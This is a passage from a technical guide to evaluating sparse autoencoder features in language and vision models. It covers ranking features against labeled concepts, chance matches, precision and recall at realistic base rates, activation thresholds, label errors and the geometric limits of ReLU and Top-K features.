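The most direct way to check a particular feature is to look for it in an SAE trained with another seed, comparing both directions and activations. If a second run would take too much compute, Lim and colleagues offer a way to estimate which features would reappear, using six statistics from a single run. Their predictor ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time. The best single statistic was the average cosine between a feature's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbors in the dictionary. Contrary to their expectations, features in crowded regions were more stable. A predictor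 trained on Pythia-70m also worked on GPT-2 when they rescaled the statistics to the new model, but did worse than chance when they didn't.

Automatic methods can produce plausible descriptions of features even when the SAE was trained on a network with random weights, so a convincing description doesn't replace any of these checks.

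## Finding the features that match a concept

Once a researcher has chosen an SAE, finding the feature for a concept is an ordinary supervised problem. The researcher collects inputs with and without the concept, runs them through the SAE, and scores every feature by how well it separates the two groups. Because an SAE may have tens of thousands of features, some will score well by chance.

### From labels to a ranking

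Labels usually apply to a whole text, but a language model's SAE produces activations for every token, so the first step is to reduce each feature's activations to one number per text. *AbsTopK* (2025) averages them over the tokens, which worked slightly better than taking the maximum. It does this for 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a text's language or a person's profession, each with 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples. The maximum might do better for a concept that appears in a single word, such as a city's name.

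One way to rank the features is by F1, which counts only whether a feature is active, not how strongly. Another common score is the difference between a feature's average activation on inputs with the concept and on inputs without it. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) first divides each feature's activations by their average when the feature is active, so that features with large activations don't rank highly because of scale alone. It also ignores the sign of the difference, so a feature that is reliably inactive on inputs with the concept can rank highly too.

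The third way starts with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on labeled activation vectors. The researcher ranks features by the cosine between the probe's weights and each feature's encoder weights. This ranking ignores the encoder bias, so a feature with the right direction may come first even if it is hardly ever active. Checking the F1 of the top candidates helps catch such features.

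F1 also requires a threshold above which the feature counts as active. The default is zero, but weak activations often occur on inputs that don't contain the concept. A higher threshold increases precision but lowers recall. The researcher can try several thresholds and keep the one with the highest F1.

### Why the best feature looks better than it is

Suppose a researcher has 40 labeled inputs, half of them with the concept, and an SAE with 65,536 features, all unrelated to the concept. Each feature has a 10% chance of being active on any given input, independently. On new data, such a feature has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.1, so its F1 is about 0.17. But on the 40 labeled inputs, the binomial distribution gives an expected 1.8 features with an F1 of at least 0.6, because they happen to be active on nine or more of the 20 inputs with the concept and on almost none of the others.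 With 400 labeled inputs, the highest-scoring feature would have an F1 of only about 0.3.

A researcher can avoid reporting a score inflated by chance matches by splitting the labeled inputs, choosing features on one part and reporting their score on the other. Everything else the researcher tunes must also be chosen on the first part, including the threshold, the number of features and the SAE itself. Searching for combinations of features makes chance matches more likely, because even a small SAE with 4,096 features has about 8.4 million pairs.

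Testing on held-out data rules out features that matched the concept only by chance in the original sample, but a random direction in activation space may happen to correlate with the concept on new data too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with core parts frozen at their random initial values performed nearly as well as fully trained ones when a probe used only the best feature. A good held-out score therefore shows that the feature predicts the concept, but is weak evidence that training discovered the concept.

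### All of them, any of them, or a weighted sum

In $k$-sparse probing, the researcher selects the $k$ highest-ranked features and trains a classifier, usually logistic regression, on their activations alone. If a probe with $k = 1$ does almost as well as one with $k = 5$, the concept is concentrated in one feature. Researchers have not agreed on a value for $k$, and *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts, tests a range of values.

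A simpler way to combine features is to require all of them to be active, or at least one. Requiring all of them can only lower recall, but it helps when each feature covers the whole concept along with different unrelated material. Requiring at least one can only raise recall, and it helps when each feature covers a different part of the concept. The table shows the F1 of two invented pairs of features on 1,000 inputs, 100 of which contain the concept.

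| Pair of features | One alone | Both active | Either active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: each active on 90 concept inputs and 108 others, independently | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Narrow: each active on a different 50 concept inputs and 5 others | 0.65 | 0 | 0.95 |

Logistic regression can learn to require both features or at least one of them. If each feature is either 0 or 1 and has a weight of 1, a threshold of 1.5 on their sum requires both, and a threshold of 0.5 requires at least one. It can also give a feature a negative weight, so that its activation counts against the concept. This flexibility makes it a better detector, but a high score for a weighted sum of five features is little evidence that any one of them should be labeled with the concept.

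### Combinations on images and reviews

Zhang and colleagues tested the all-active rule on the ten image classes of Imagenette and on sentences from Yelp reviews with one to five stars. They trained SAEs on vectors from two embedding models. For each concept, they ranked the features by F1 and required the top $N$ to be active together, for every $N$ up to 20.

With a ReLU SAE 16 times as wide as the image embeddings, the best single feature for tench had an F1 of 0.446, and five features together reached 0.768. For one-star sentences, using three features instead of one raised F1 only from 0.541 to 0.590. This may be partly because each Yelp sentence is labeled with the rating of its whole review, so even "We sat by the window" counts as a one-star sentence if it comes from a one-star review.

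Across all the SAEs tested, 13 of the 15 concepts got their best ReLU score from several features. But for 12 of the 15, a single Top-K feature gave the best score overall. A ReLU feature has one flat boundary, so a concept with other material on several sides needs several features. Under the Top-K rule, competition from other features adds boundaries, so one feature can be enough, though that feature isn't necessarily simpler.

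These counts are slightly biased toward the combinations. Zhang and colleagues chose the $N$ with the best test score, and $N = 1$ was one of the options, so a combination could never score worse than the single feature.

The best number of features rose with L0, with a rank correlation of 0.76 to 0.82 among SAEs of the same width. In a very sparse SAE, each feature covers a small part of the concept, so requiring a second feature to be active mostly lowers recall. In a dense SAE, many broad features are active together, so many are needed to exclude everything outside the concept. Combining features helped most clearly at intermediate L0, where F1 rose over the first few features and then fell. Wider ReLU SAEs tended to need fewer features at a similar L0, but on Yelp this trend varied too much between concepts to be strong evidence.

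Ranking features one by one is a sensible default, although the top five may be near-duplicates that exclude the same inputs. On two-dimensional artificial data, where Zhang and colleagues could try every combination, the simple ranking came very close to the best possible F1 but needed more features to do so. On the real data, it usually matched or beat the more elaborate methods they tried, including sparse logistic regression.

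### A dictionary built from labels

An F1 of 0.77 would be easier to judge if we knew how well a good dictionary could do. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) built a standard for comparison on one narrow task. GPT-2 Small has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Three attributes describe each sentence: the recipient, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

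For every value of an attribute, they computed a supervised feature from averages. If $a(p)$ is the activation vector for sentence $p$, the feature for the recipient Mary is

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a(p) \mid \text{recipient is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a(p)].$$

The overall average plus three such features, one per attribute, gives a reconstruction of $a(p)$. These features have an F1 of 1 by definition, so Makelov and colleagues compared the dictionaries by editing activations. They subtracted the feature for one recipient, added the feature for another, and checked whether the model then predicted the same word as it did with the activation vector from a sentence with the new recipient.

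For the SAEs, an edit could remove one feature and add another. Ordinary ReLU SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary. Top-K SAEs were competitive with it, as were gated SAEs, which use a separate gate to determine whether a feature is active. Both were most competitive when a search picked the features that brought the activation vector closest to the target. Choosing features by their F1 for the two names worked less well, so the feature that best detects a name isn't always the best one for changing it.

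This setting is favorable for SAEs. The competitive ones were trained on the task's own sentences, which follow a few templates, and earlier work had already established which attributes the model uses, whereas no list of such attributes exists for most concepts.

### From a feature to a name

Someone who already has labels for a concept may not need an SAE to detect it. Peng and colleagues cite a comparison on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers trained on SAE features did not outperform classifiers trained on the model's activation vectors. They argue that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to specify, such as what makes people click on a headline. In that case, researchers start with a feature and then look for a name for it.

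Zhang and colleagues used a strict version of the usual naming procedure on 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The inputs were the 168,964 vocabulary tokens made up only of English letters, and the task was to give each token's first letter. For each feature, they showed Claude Haiku 5.5 30 tokens that activate it and 30 that don't, matched for length, frequency and whether they are English words. Without this matching, Haiku could score well with a rule like "long rare words". Haiku had to write a rule of at most 20 words or answer that there was no clear pattern. In a separate query, it used only the rule to pick out the new tokens that fit.

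The model wrote a rule for 79% of randomly chosen features, but only 26% of the features passed the test on new tokens. A rule passed if its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating tokens it accepted and the share of other tokens it rejected, was at least 0.75. Most of the rules therefore described, at best, the core of the feature.

Even a good score on new tokens can mislead. One rule, for the feature matched to the letter b, scored 0.93 on the held-out sample but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The sample had a fixed number of tokens from each group, whereas most tokens in the vocabulary don't activate the feature. For example, a rule that accepts 90% of the tokens that activate a feature and 5% of the rest has an F1 of 0.92 when the two groups are the same size. If the feature is active on only 4% of tokens, false positives outnumber true positives and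 the F1 falls to 0.58.

### When the two directions disagree

The feature that best matches a concept may match a different concept better. Suppose a dataset includes 1,000 pictures of animals, 300 of them dogs, and a feature is active on all the dogs, 100 of the other animals and nothing else. Its F1 is 0.57 for "animal" and 0.86 for "dog". If no other feature has a higher F1 for "animal", a search for the best "animal" feature will return this one, even though a search for the concept that best fits this feature would return "dog".

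Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens on artificial data, with 12 partly overlapping clusters of points as the concepts. For each concept, they took the features active on all its training points and found the region where those features are all active. They called a concept a parent if its region contained another whole concept, and a child if its region contained no other concept but the concept itself lay inside another concept's region. Then they selected the best combination of features for each concept and checked which concept that combination fitted best.

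| | ReLU | Top-K |
|---|---|---|
| Parents whose combination fits another concept better | 83% | 80% |
| Children whose combination fits another concept better | 2.5% | 4.8% |

In 70 to 74% of cases, the other concept had the largest share inside the parent's region. The labels in this experiment contain no hierarchy, so "parent" and "child" describe only the positions of the learned regions. Real categories such as "animal" and "dog" may behave differently, and the percentages shouldn't be assumed to hold for language models.

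Zhang and colleagues did find a related problem in the Gemma SAEs. They treated the tokens that fit a feature's written rule as a new concept and searched for its feature. Searching by F1 returned the original feature 66% of the time, but choosing the smallest feature that covered at least 70% of the concept returned it only 26% of the time. A researcher who has found a feature for a concept should therefore also score it against neighboring, broader and narrower concepts, and report if one of them fits better.

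### Concepts without a word

The disagreement may also arise because none of the candidate concepts describes the feature correctly. Zhang and colleagues matched features in Gemma to letters, but only 5% of those features were active on almost exactly the tokens that start with their letter. The feature for b, for example, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". The typical feature seemed to respond to a letter near the start of the token, but no simple description they tried had an F1 above 0.65.

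In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that we should expect this, because humans and machines divide up the world differently. They discuss a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI found in 2017, whose activity tracked the sentiment of film reviews fairly well. Calling it "sentiment" encourages people to assume that it matches the human concept, so they propose a new word for the machine's version. As evidence that machine concepts can be useful, they cite work that extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters.

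One objection to coining a new word for a concept is that a long enough description in ordinary words would do. Hewitt and colleagues accept that such a description may exist but say it would be too clumsy to use, like having to talk about houses without the word "house". That is a reason to coin a word once someone understands the concept, but it doesn't help decide whether a given feature represents a concept.

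Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), extends the idea to a network's own neurons. He sees a V shape behind InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron. He argues that apparent mixtures like this one mostly come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with a core pattern and develops related offshoots. He presents this as a working hypothesis and thinks it makes SAEs less necessary.

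Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the hypothesis little more than a hunch, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons per token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. That makes a large model harder to interpret, although each neuron could still be coherent.

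People can defend any feature, however muddled, as "a concept we have no word for". A proposed concept should therefore predict how the feature responds to new examples. If the neuron detects a V shape, it should respond to a V-shaped collar and stay inactive on a cat seen from behind.

Zhang and colleagues applied a test of this kind to 120 pairs of features that were active together far more often than chance. For 31% of the pairs, a written rule predicted the shared tokens with an F1 above 0.7, so some odd mixtures do contain a coherent concept. For example, one pair combined a feature for forms of "add" with a feature for verbs of sorting, and the tokens they shared were verbs for adding, inserting or deleting. But the language model could not describe a pattern in six of the pairs, which apparently have no coherent concept.

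### What activates a feature and what it does

A feature's activations also don't show how it affects the network's output. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, using three kinds of SAE for Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features. They reconstructed an activation vector with and without one feature, ran the rest of the model on both versions, and recorded the difference in the scores of all possible next tokens. Comparing two reconstructions keeps the SAE's own error out of the result. They repeated the measurement for the same feature in many contexts.

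If a feature had one fixed effect, these differences would all point the same way, but they rarely did in any kind of SAE. Hoang and colleagues call features tied to stable facts, such as which country a city is in, value-like. The effects of these features were more often confined to a few directions. Pointer-like features, which take part in an operation such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, mostly had scattered effects. The word to be copied changes from one prompt to the next, so this scatter doesn't mean the feature is faulty.

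A name based on activations can accurately describe when a feature is active but be a poor guide to what happens when someone strengthens or removes it. Hoang and colleagues point to earlier work in which selecting features by activation missed features that had the desired effect on the output. For changing the model's behavior, it is better to rank features by their measured effects than by F1.

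The outputs of a feature or neuron can also show what connects inputs that seem unrelated. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the token "John" more likely. The neuron's automated description, which is based on its activations, doesn't include the name.

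## Measuring false alarms and misses

People usually name a feature by reading the inputs on which it is most active. These examples can reveal false alarms but not misses, because the feature is active on all of them. Suppose a feature is active on 80 inputs, 60 of them about tax law. Its recall is 0.60 if the data contain 100 inputs about tax law, but only 0.06 if they contain 1,000. Reading the 80 active inputs can't show which is the case. To count misses, researchers have to find instances of the concept without relying on the feature.

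### The Arabic-script feature

Bricken and colleagues did this in 2023 for a feature of their small language model that responds to Arabic script. They tested its "specificity" and its "sensitivity", which are their names for precision and recall. (In medical statistics, "specificity" means the share of negative cases that test negative, which is a different quantity.)

Arabic script has its own blocks of character codes, so a program can score every token by comparing how likely its characters are in Arabic script and in the data as a whole. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The odds that a token is Arabic rise from 0.0013 to about 4.3 when the feature is active, so the feature is about 3,300 times as likely to be active on an Arabic token as on a non-Arabic one. Even if it were active on every Arabic token, its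 false-alarm rate, the share of non-Arabic tokens that activate it, would be only 0.03%.

In a random sample of text, the Arabic feature was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the", and a different Arabic feature was active on exactly those five. When the tokenizer split an Arabic character into several tokens, the feature was typically active only on the last, while another feature was active on the first. Other features in the SAE therefore cover these tokens that the single feature misses. Over 40 million tokens, the feature's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the automatic score. Bricken and colleagues call this substantial, but a correlation doesn't separate the effect of misses from that of false alarms.

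They also say that they picked this feature because it was easy to analyze. A feature for text about fantasy games, for example, would be harder to analyze because no range of character codes identifies such text. They checked for false alarms more carefully than for misses because their main aim was to rule out polysemanticity.

### Rare concepts and balanced samples

When a concept is rare, as most are, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than hits. For example, if 1% of 10,000 inputs contain the concept, a feature with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate is active on 90 of the 100 inputs with the concept and 99 of the 9,900 without it. Its precision is 90/189, or 48%. On a balanced sample with 5,000 inputs of each kind, the same feature has 4,500 hits and 50 false alarms, so its precision is 99%.

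In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs contain the concept, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false-alarm rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The table applies this formula to the same feature at four frequencies.

| Share of inputs with the concept | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.15 |

A balanced sample is still useful, because $r$ and $f$ don't depend on how common the concept is, provided that the inputs in each group are typical. The researcher can measure both and calculate the precision at the real frequency. But this takes a great many inputs without the concept. If the feature is active on none of 500 such inputs, the 95% confidence limit for its false-alarm rate is still 0.6%. For a concept as rare as Arabic script in that training data, and a recall of 90%, the precision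 could then be as low as 16%. Estimating precision directly often takes less work. The researcher draws a random sample of everything that activates the feature, including the weak activations, and checks how much of it belongs to the concept.

The written rule for the letter b in Gemma-2-2B had this problem, doing much better on held-out samples than on the whole vocabulary. The letter features themselves also produce many false alarms. In the most common case Zhang and colleagues found, a letter's feature covered about 97% of the tokens that start with the letter, but the total number of tokens it was active on was 2.7 times the number that start with the letter. Its precision was therefore roughly 0.36, and nearly all of its errors were false alarms.

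Balanced samples also made a poor description look like a good one. On samples with equal numbers of tokens from each group, "contains the letter" scored 0.78 as a description of these features, compared with 0.56 for the letter itself. No simple description scored that high on the whole vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend scoring descriptions on the whole vocabulary. This is easy for single tokens, but no one can test every English sentence, so descriptions of sentences have to be scored on a large random sample.

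These features missed few tokens, and many of those were non-English words, such as Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber-". A linear probe that read the first letter from the activation vectors was right for 97% of the tokens the features caught, but for only 36% of those they missed. The network itself seems to encode the first letter weakly in the tokens that were missed. If so, a better SAE wouldn't help much.

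### Searching for misses

For a concept with no automatic test, a language model can find the relevant text. Turner, Jermyn and Batson, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 text snippets from 0 to 10 for relevance to each of four concepts, all of them names of well-known features from the Claude 3 Sonnet study. The Golden Gate Bridge appeared too rarely to give a result. The features for brain science, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions were inactive on most of the relevant snippets, even where the rating was very high. For example, the tourist-attraction feature was inactive throughout a passage about the temples of Angkor Wat.

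Other features in the same SAE did better. One that responds to the history of tourist attractions was active in every snippet with a rating of 9 or 10. The feature that was active in the most brain-science snippets seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on human subjects, whether or not the experiments concerned the brain, so its higher recall probably came with lower precision.

It is hard to know what to blame for the misses. The feature may respond unreliably to its own concept, or "popular tourist attractions" may simply be too broad a name for it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, get around this by never naming the feature. Their test has four steps:

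1. Run 2 million tokens of ordinary text through the model and collect 15 snippets that activate the feature. Ten are the strongest examples, and the other five come from a random draw that favors stronger activations. Each snippet includes ten tokens on either side of the activating one.
2. Show the snippets to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked. Ask it for new texts that keep whatever the snippets have in common and vary in the same ways.
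3. Run ten of the new texts through the model and the SAE.
4. Calculate the feature's sensitivity, which is the share of the new texts that activate it.

Two filters remove features before the test. A feature must be active at least 15 times in the 2 million tokens, and at least 90% of its snippets must still activate it after the researchers cut them out of the surrounding text. The second filter excludes features that need long context, which would fail on the short new texts for that reason alone.

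Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million features, and 2,061 passed the filters. Most of these had high sensitivity. But among the 1,347 that also scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test of interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. So about 6% of the features that seem easiest to understand were inactive on at least half of the texts written to resemble their own examples. With only ten texts per feature, some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time if the texts were independent, but chance is a much weaker explanation for the 23 features that scored 0.2 or less.

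Human annotators checked whether the generated texts were just bad imitations by comparing 102 texts with a feature's real examples, without knowing where each text came from. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature, they judged 79% indistinguishable from the examples and only one unrelated. They judged 83% of the 24 real examples in the test indistinguishable, and all 16 texts written for a different feature weakly related or unrelated. The samples are too small to rule out a moderate difference between generated and real texts, but the results make it unlikely that bad imitations explain most of the failures. The language model also copied little from the real examples. A generated text shared a run of five or more tokens with a real example 3.1% of the time, slightly less often than two real examples did with each other.

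Sensitivity also fell as SAEs got wider. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million, and reweighting the features to match their frequencies didn't remove the gap. The same trend appeared in seven types of SAE on two language models. At a fixed width, SAEs with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity. A wide SAE is more likely to have a feature for a rare concept, but its average feature activates less reliably on texts like that feature's own examples.

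### What the sensitivity test leaves out

The filters removed a larger share of the features in wider SAEs, 51% at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a million. In a separate collection of 112 smaller SAEs, average sensitivity was 0.83 before the second filter and 0.98 after it. Some of that increase is justified, because a feature for the end of a long legal argument shouldn't be expected to respond to only twenty tokens of text. But the filter can't separate such features from ones that respond erratically for no good reason, so it removes both. The published averages therefore describe the features that are common and need little context.

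The filter may also make the decline with width look smaller. In the smaller collection, before filtering, sensitivity averaged 0.92 for the Gemma SAEs with 4,000 features and between 0.78 and 0.89 for the various types with 65,000. After filtering, all of them averaged about 0.98. For the larger SAEs, Tian and colleagues found the decline at every cutoff they tried, so the filter didn't create the trend. Without the filter, the gap could well be larger than the one they report, although some of it would come from features that need more context.

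Short texts remained a problem even for the features that passed. In about 30% of the generated texts, five or fewer tokens came before the one meant to activate the feature, and these texts failed more often. Eight features with excellent interpretability scores had a sensitivity of zero, and short texts may be the reason for three of them.

A bigger limitation is that the test measures whether a feature is consistent with its own examples, not its recall on a human concept. Suppose someone labels a feature "mathematics" when all its strong examples are about geometry. The language model will write new texts about geometry, and if the feature is active on every one, its sensitivity will be 1 even if it misses all of algebra. The test also leaves out many misses due to feature absorption, where a more specific feature is active instead, because those cases never appear among the examples.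 Using the feature to detect mathematics still requires labeled texts about mathematics, including algebra. The generated texts are more useful for finding out whether a feature has a dependable meaning.

### Where to put the threshold

All these tests count a feature as active whenever its activation is above zero, but weak and strong activations can have very different error rates. When the feature studied by Bricken and colleagues was barely active, only 25% of the tokens were in Arabic script, compared with 98% when its activation was above 5. Raising the threshold would remove most of the false alarms but also miss the Arabic tokens with weak activations. Bricken and colleagues point out that strong activations also have a larger effect on the model's predictions, so false alarms from weak activations matter less for explaining the model than for detecting Arabic.

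In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) argue that the most reliable evidence for a concept is a small number of very high activations, which they call SuperActivators. Most of their results concern linear probes. They scored each token by the dot product of its activation vector with the probe's direction, then compared tokens inside and outside the concept. In one set of images, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens inside the concept scored above the 98th percentile of those outside it, but most images of the concept had at least one such token.

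Their explanation concerns attention, the operation by which a transformer passes information between tokens. Some parts of it both look for a concept's direction and add more of that direction to the tokens where they find it. In a simplified model of this process, the gap between the scores of tokens $a$ and $b$ changes from one layer to the next by

$$s_a' - s_b' = (1 + \lambda\gamma V)(s_a - s_b),$$

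where $\gamma$ is how strongly attention responds to the concept, $\lambda$ is how strongly it writes the concept back, and $V$ is an average variance of the scores, weighted by attention. All three are positive, so gaps grow. They grow fastest among the highest scores when the attention-weighted scores are skewed upwards.

To detect a concept in a whole image or text, Goldberg and colleagues checked whether any token passed a threshold chosen on validation data. This method had an F1 of 0.83 on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, compared with 0.69 for the next best method, asking the model directly. For most concepts, F1 was highest when only the top 5 to 10% of the activations inside the concept passed the threshold.

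A strict threshold suits this kind of detection. If each token has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a text of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance of at least one. But if the threshold catches only 10% of the tokens inside the concept, a text with 20 such tokens still has an 88% chance of at least one hit. Real activations aren't independent, so the exact figures will differ, but false alarms still accumulate over a long text and a few strong hits are still enough.

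SAE features were the one exception. With them, the detector scored about the same however many activations it let through, and on COCO it did no better than averaging over all tokens (0.578 against 0.579). Goldberg and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty already removes weak activations and shrinks strong ones, which would leave less contrast between the two. So the 5 to 10% rule isn't a good default for an SAE feature. F1 can also stay flat while precision rises and recall falls, so it is safer to plot precision and recall separately against the threshold, as the Arabic example suggests.

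The unit of counting can matter even more than the threshold. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained SAEs on ESM-2, a protein model whose tokens are amino acids. One feature was active on just two positions in a protein region called the tyrosine recombinase domain. It made no false alarms and found all 45 of these domains in the test data. Because the domains are hundreds of amino acids long, its recall was 0.011 per amino acid but 1.0 per domain. Simon and Zou therefore combined precision per amino acid with recall per domain. Their score is suitable for testing whether a feature detects that a protein contains the domain, but it greatly overstates how well the feature shows where the domain begins and ends.

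### When the label is wrong

When the feature and the label disagree, the label is sometimes wrong, although we have so far counted every disagreement against the feature. Bricken and colleagues found this when they tested a feature for DNA sequences against an automatic score for strings of the letters A, T, C and G. The score missed sequences that contained spaces, punctuation or missing letters, but the feature caught them.

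Protein databases offer better-documented cases of missing labels that look like false alarms. Simon and Zou took their labels from Swiss-Prot, an expert-reviewed protein database. One feature was active on a single amino acid within a short pattern called the Nudix box. Every protein with a high activation except one had the Nudix label. A second database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif for that protein, so the apparent false alarm was almost certainly a missing label. They found a similar missing label for a feature that responds to a domain called peptidase S1, again with support from InterPro. A third feature pointed to possible binding sites in a family of enzymes, but most of those proteins had no binding-site labels to check against, and Simon and Zou say these suggestions need more validation.

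Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) turned this into an automatic search in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*. They compared features with more than 20 sources of labels and checked whether the regions that activate a feature have similar three-dimensional structures. The search identified at least 491 missing labels in CATH, a classification of protein structures.

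Label errors distort precision and recall in different ways. If a feature is active on exactly the 100 inputs out of 10,000 that contain a concept, its true precision and recall are both 1. If annotators overlook 20 of those 100 inputs, the feature's measured precision falls to 0.80, while its measured recall stays at 1. If they instead wrongly add the label to 1% of the other 9,900 inputs, measured precision stays at 1, but measured recall falls to 0.50 because the feature seems to miss 99 instances. For a rare concept, a low rate of wrongly added labels can distort the scores more than a fairly high rate of overlooked ones.

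Rechecking only the false alarms and raising the precision when some prove correct biases the result, because nobody has looked for hits that were really false alarms, or for unlabeled instances that the feature also missed. A fairer check is to draw a random sample from each of the four groups (hits, false alarms, misses and correct rejections) and have annotators relabel every example without seeing the activations or the old labels. The corrected counts then have to be weighted by the size of each group, since correct rejections vastly outnumber the rest. A second database can replace the annotators if its labels were made without reference to the feature.

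## When the shape of a concept does not fit a feature

Some false alarms and misses would remain even with perfect labels and unlimited training data. An SAE's activation rule limits the shape of a feature's activation region, and the concept may have a different shape.

### Flat boundaries and gaps

A ReLU feature is active wherever its score, $\langle w, x\rangle + b$, is above zero. The points where the score is zero form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The feature is active everywhere on one side of this boundary, however far away, and nowhere on the other. The active region is called a half-space.

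Several ReLU features are active together only where their half-spaces overlap. In two dimensions, the overlap of three half-spaces can be a triangle. The overlap is always convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. This is because each feature's score changes linearly along that line, so if it is positive at both ends, it is positive everywhere between them.

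A Top-K feature can have a more complicated region, because other features can displace it. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the input is a single number $x$ and the SAE keeps the two highest of three scores.

| x | Score of feature 1 (always 1) | Score of feature 2 (x + 2) | Score of feature 3 (−x + 2) | Feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | active |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | inactive |
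| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | active |

Features 2 and 3 both score above 1 when $x$ is between −1 and 1, so feature 1 is inactive there and active on either side, although its own score never changes. In general, a feature's activation region under Top-K consists of a finite number of convex pieces, but the whole region need not be convex.

Displacement can make the match with a concept better or worse. Let $P$ be the region where a feature's score is positive, $I$ the part of $P$ where other features displace it, and $C$ the concept. The Top-K error is then

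$$\text{error}(P \setminus I) = \text{error}(P) + \Pr(C \cap I) - \Pr(I \setminus C).$$

The second term counts new misses, and the third counts false alarms that disappear. Displacement therefore helps if it removes more false alarms than it adds misses. The formula compares the two rules on the same scores, whereas separately trained ReLU and Top-K SAEs have different weights.

### When a perfect match is possible

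The conditions that Zhang and colleagues give for separating a concept use its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the concept. Let $D$ be all the data outside the concept $C$. A bar over a set means that the set includes its edge. One ReLU feature can separate the concept perfectly if and only if

$$\operatorname{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{\operatorname{Conv}(D)} = \varnothing,$$

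that is, if the hull of the concept and the hull of everything else don't meet. A combination of ReLU features can do it if and only if

$$\operatorname{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{D} = \varnothing,$$

so the other data only have to stay out of the concept's own hull. A concept with neighbors on every side fails the first condition, because the hull of its neighbors covers it. It can still meet the second, because different features can exclude different neighbors. For any point outside the hull, there is a flat boundary with the concept on one side and that point on the other, and the proof shows that a finite number of such boundaries can exclude all the other data. The second condition is also necessary, since any convex region that covers the concept must cover its hull.

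Suppose a network places restaurant reviews along a straight line, from one star to five. The concept "extreme review" covers the two ends of the line, so its convex hull also contains all the reviews in between. A set of ReLU features that must all be active therefore cannot separate extreme reviews from the rest. Two ReLU features could separate them if only one had to be active, and so could a single Top-K feature that is active at both ends but not in the middle.

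The theorems establish what suitably chosen features could do, given as many as necessary, but not which features training finds. On the Imagenette images, a linear classifier trained with labels had an F1 of about 0.998 on its own training data, so nearly perfect flat boundaries exist for these classes. The best combinations of SAE features reached 0.897 with Top-K and 0.752 with ReLU. The comparison is uneven because the SAEs were trained without labels, but it makes it unlikely that most of their errors come from class shapes that features cannot fit.

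### A concept surrounded by others

To see the effect of shape alone, Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on eight separate clusters in a plane, each with 10,000 points. A straight line can separate a cluster at the edge from all the others, and one ReLU feature reached an F1 of 1 for such a cluster. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best single ReLU feature had an F1 of 0.405. If that feature was active on the whole cluster, it must also have been active on almost three times as many points from other clusters. Seven features together reached 0.887. In a Top-K SAE, the best single feature reached 0.441, and three together reached 0.958.

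The setup differs from that of a real SAE in some respects. The dictionary had only 16 features, and in the ReLU SAE an average of nine were active on each point. The scores are also the best of ten random seeds, which is reasonable for showing that something is possible but overstates how well a typical run would do.

A concept with a simple shape can still need several features if the SAE hasn't learned the one that would fit it. One feature would have been enough for the easy cluster, but the best one in the same ReLU SAE had an F1 of only 0.475, while three together had 0.996. A linear probe can help identify the cause. If a probe separates the concept and no single feature does, the problem is in the SAE's dictionary rather than the concept's shape.

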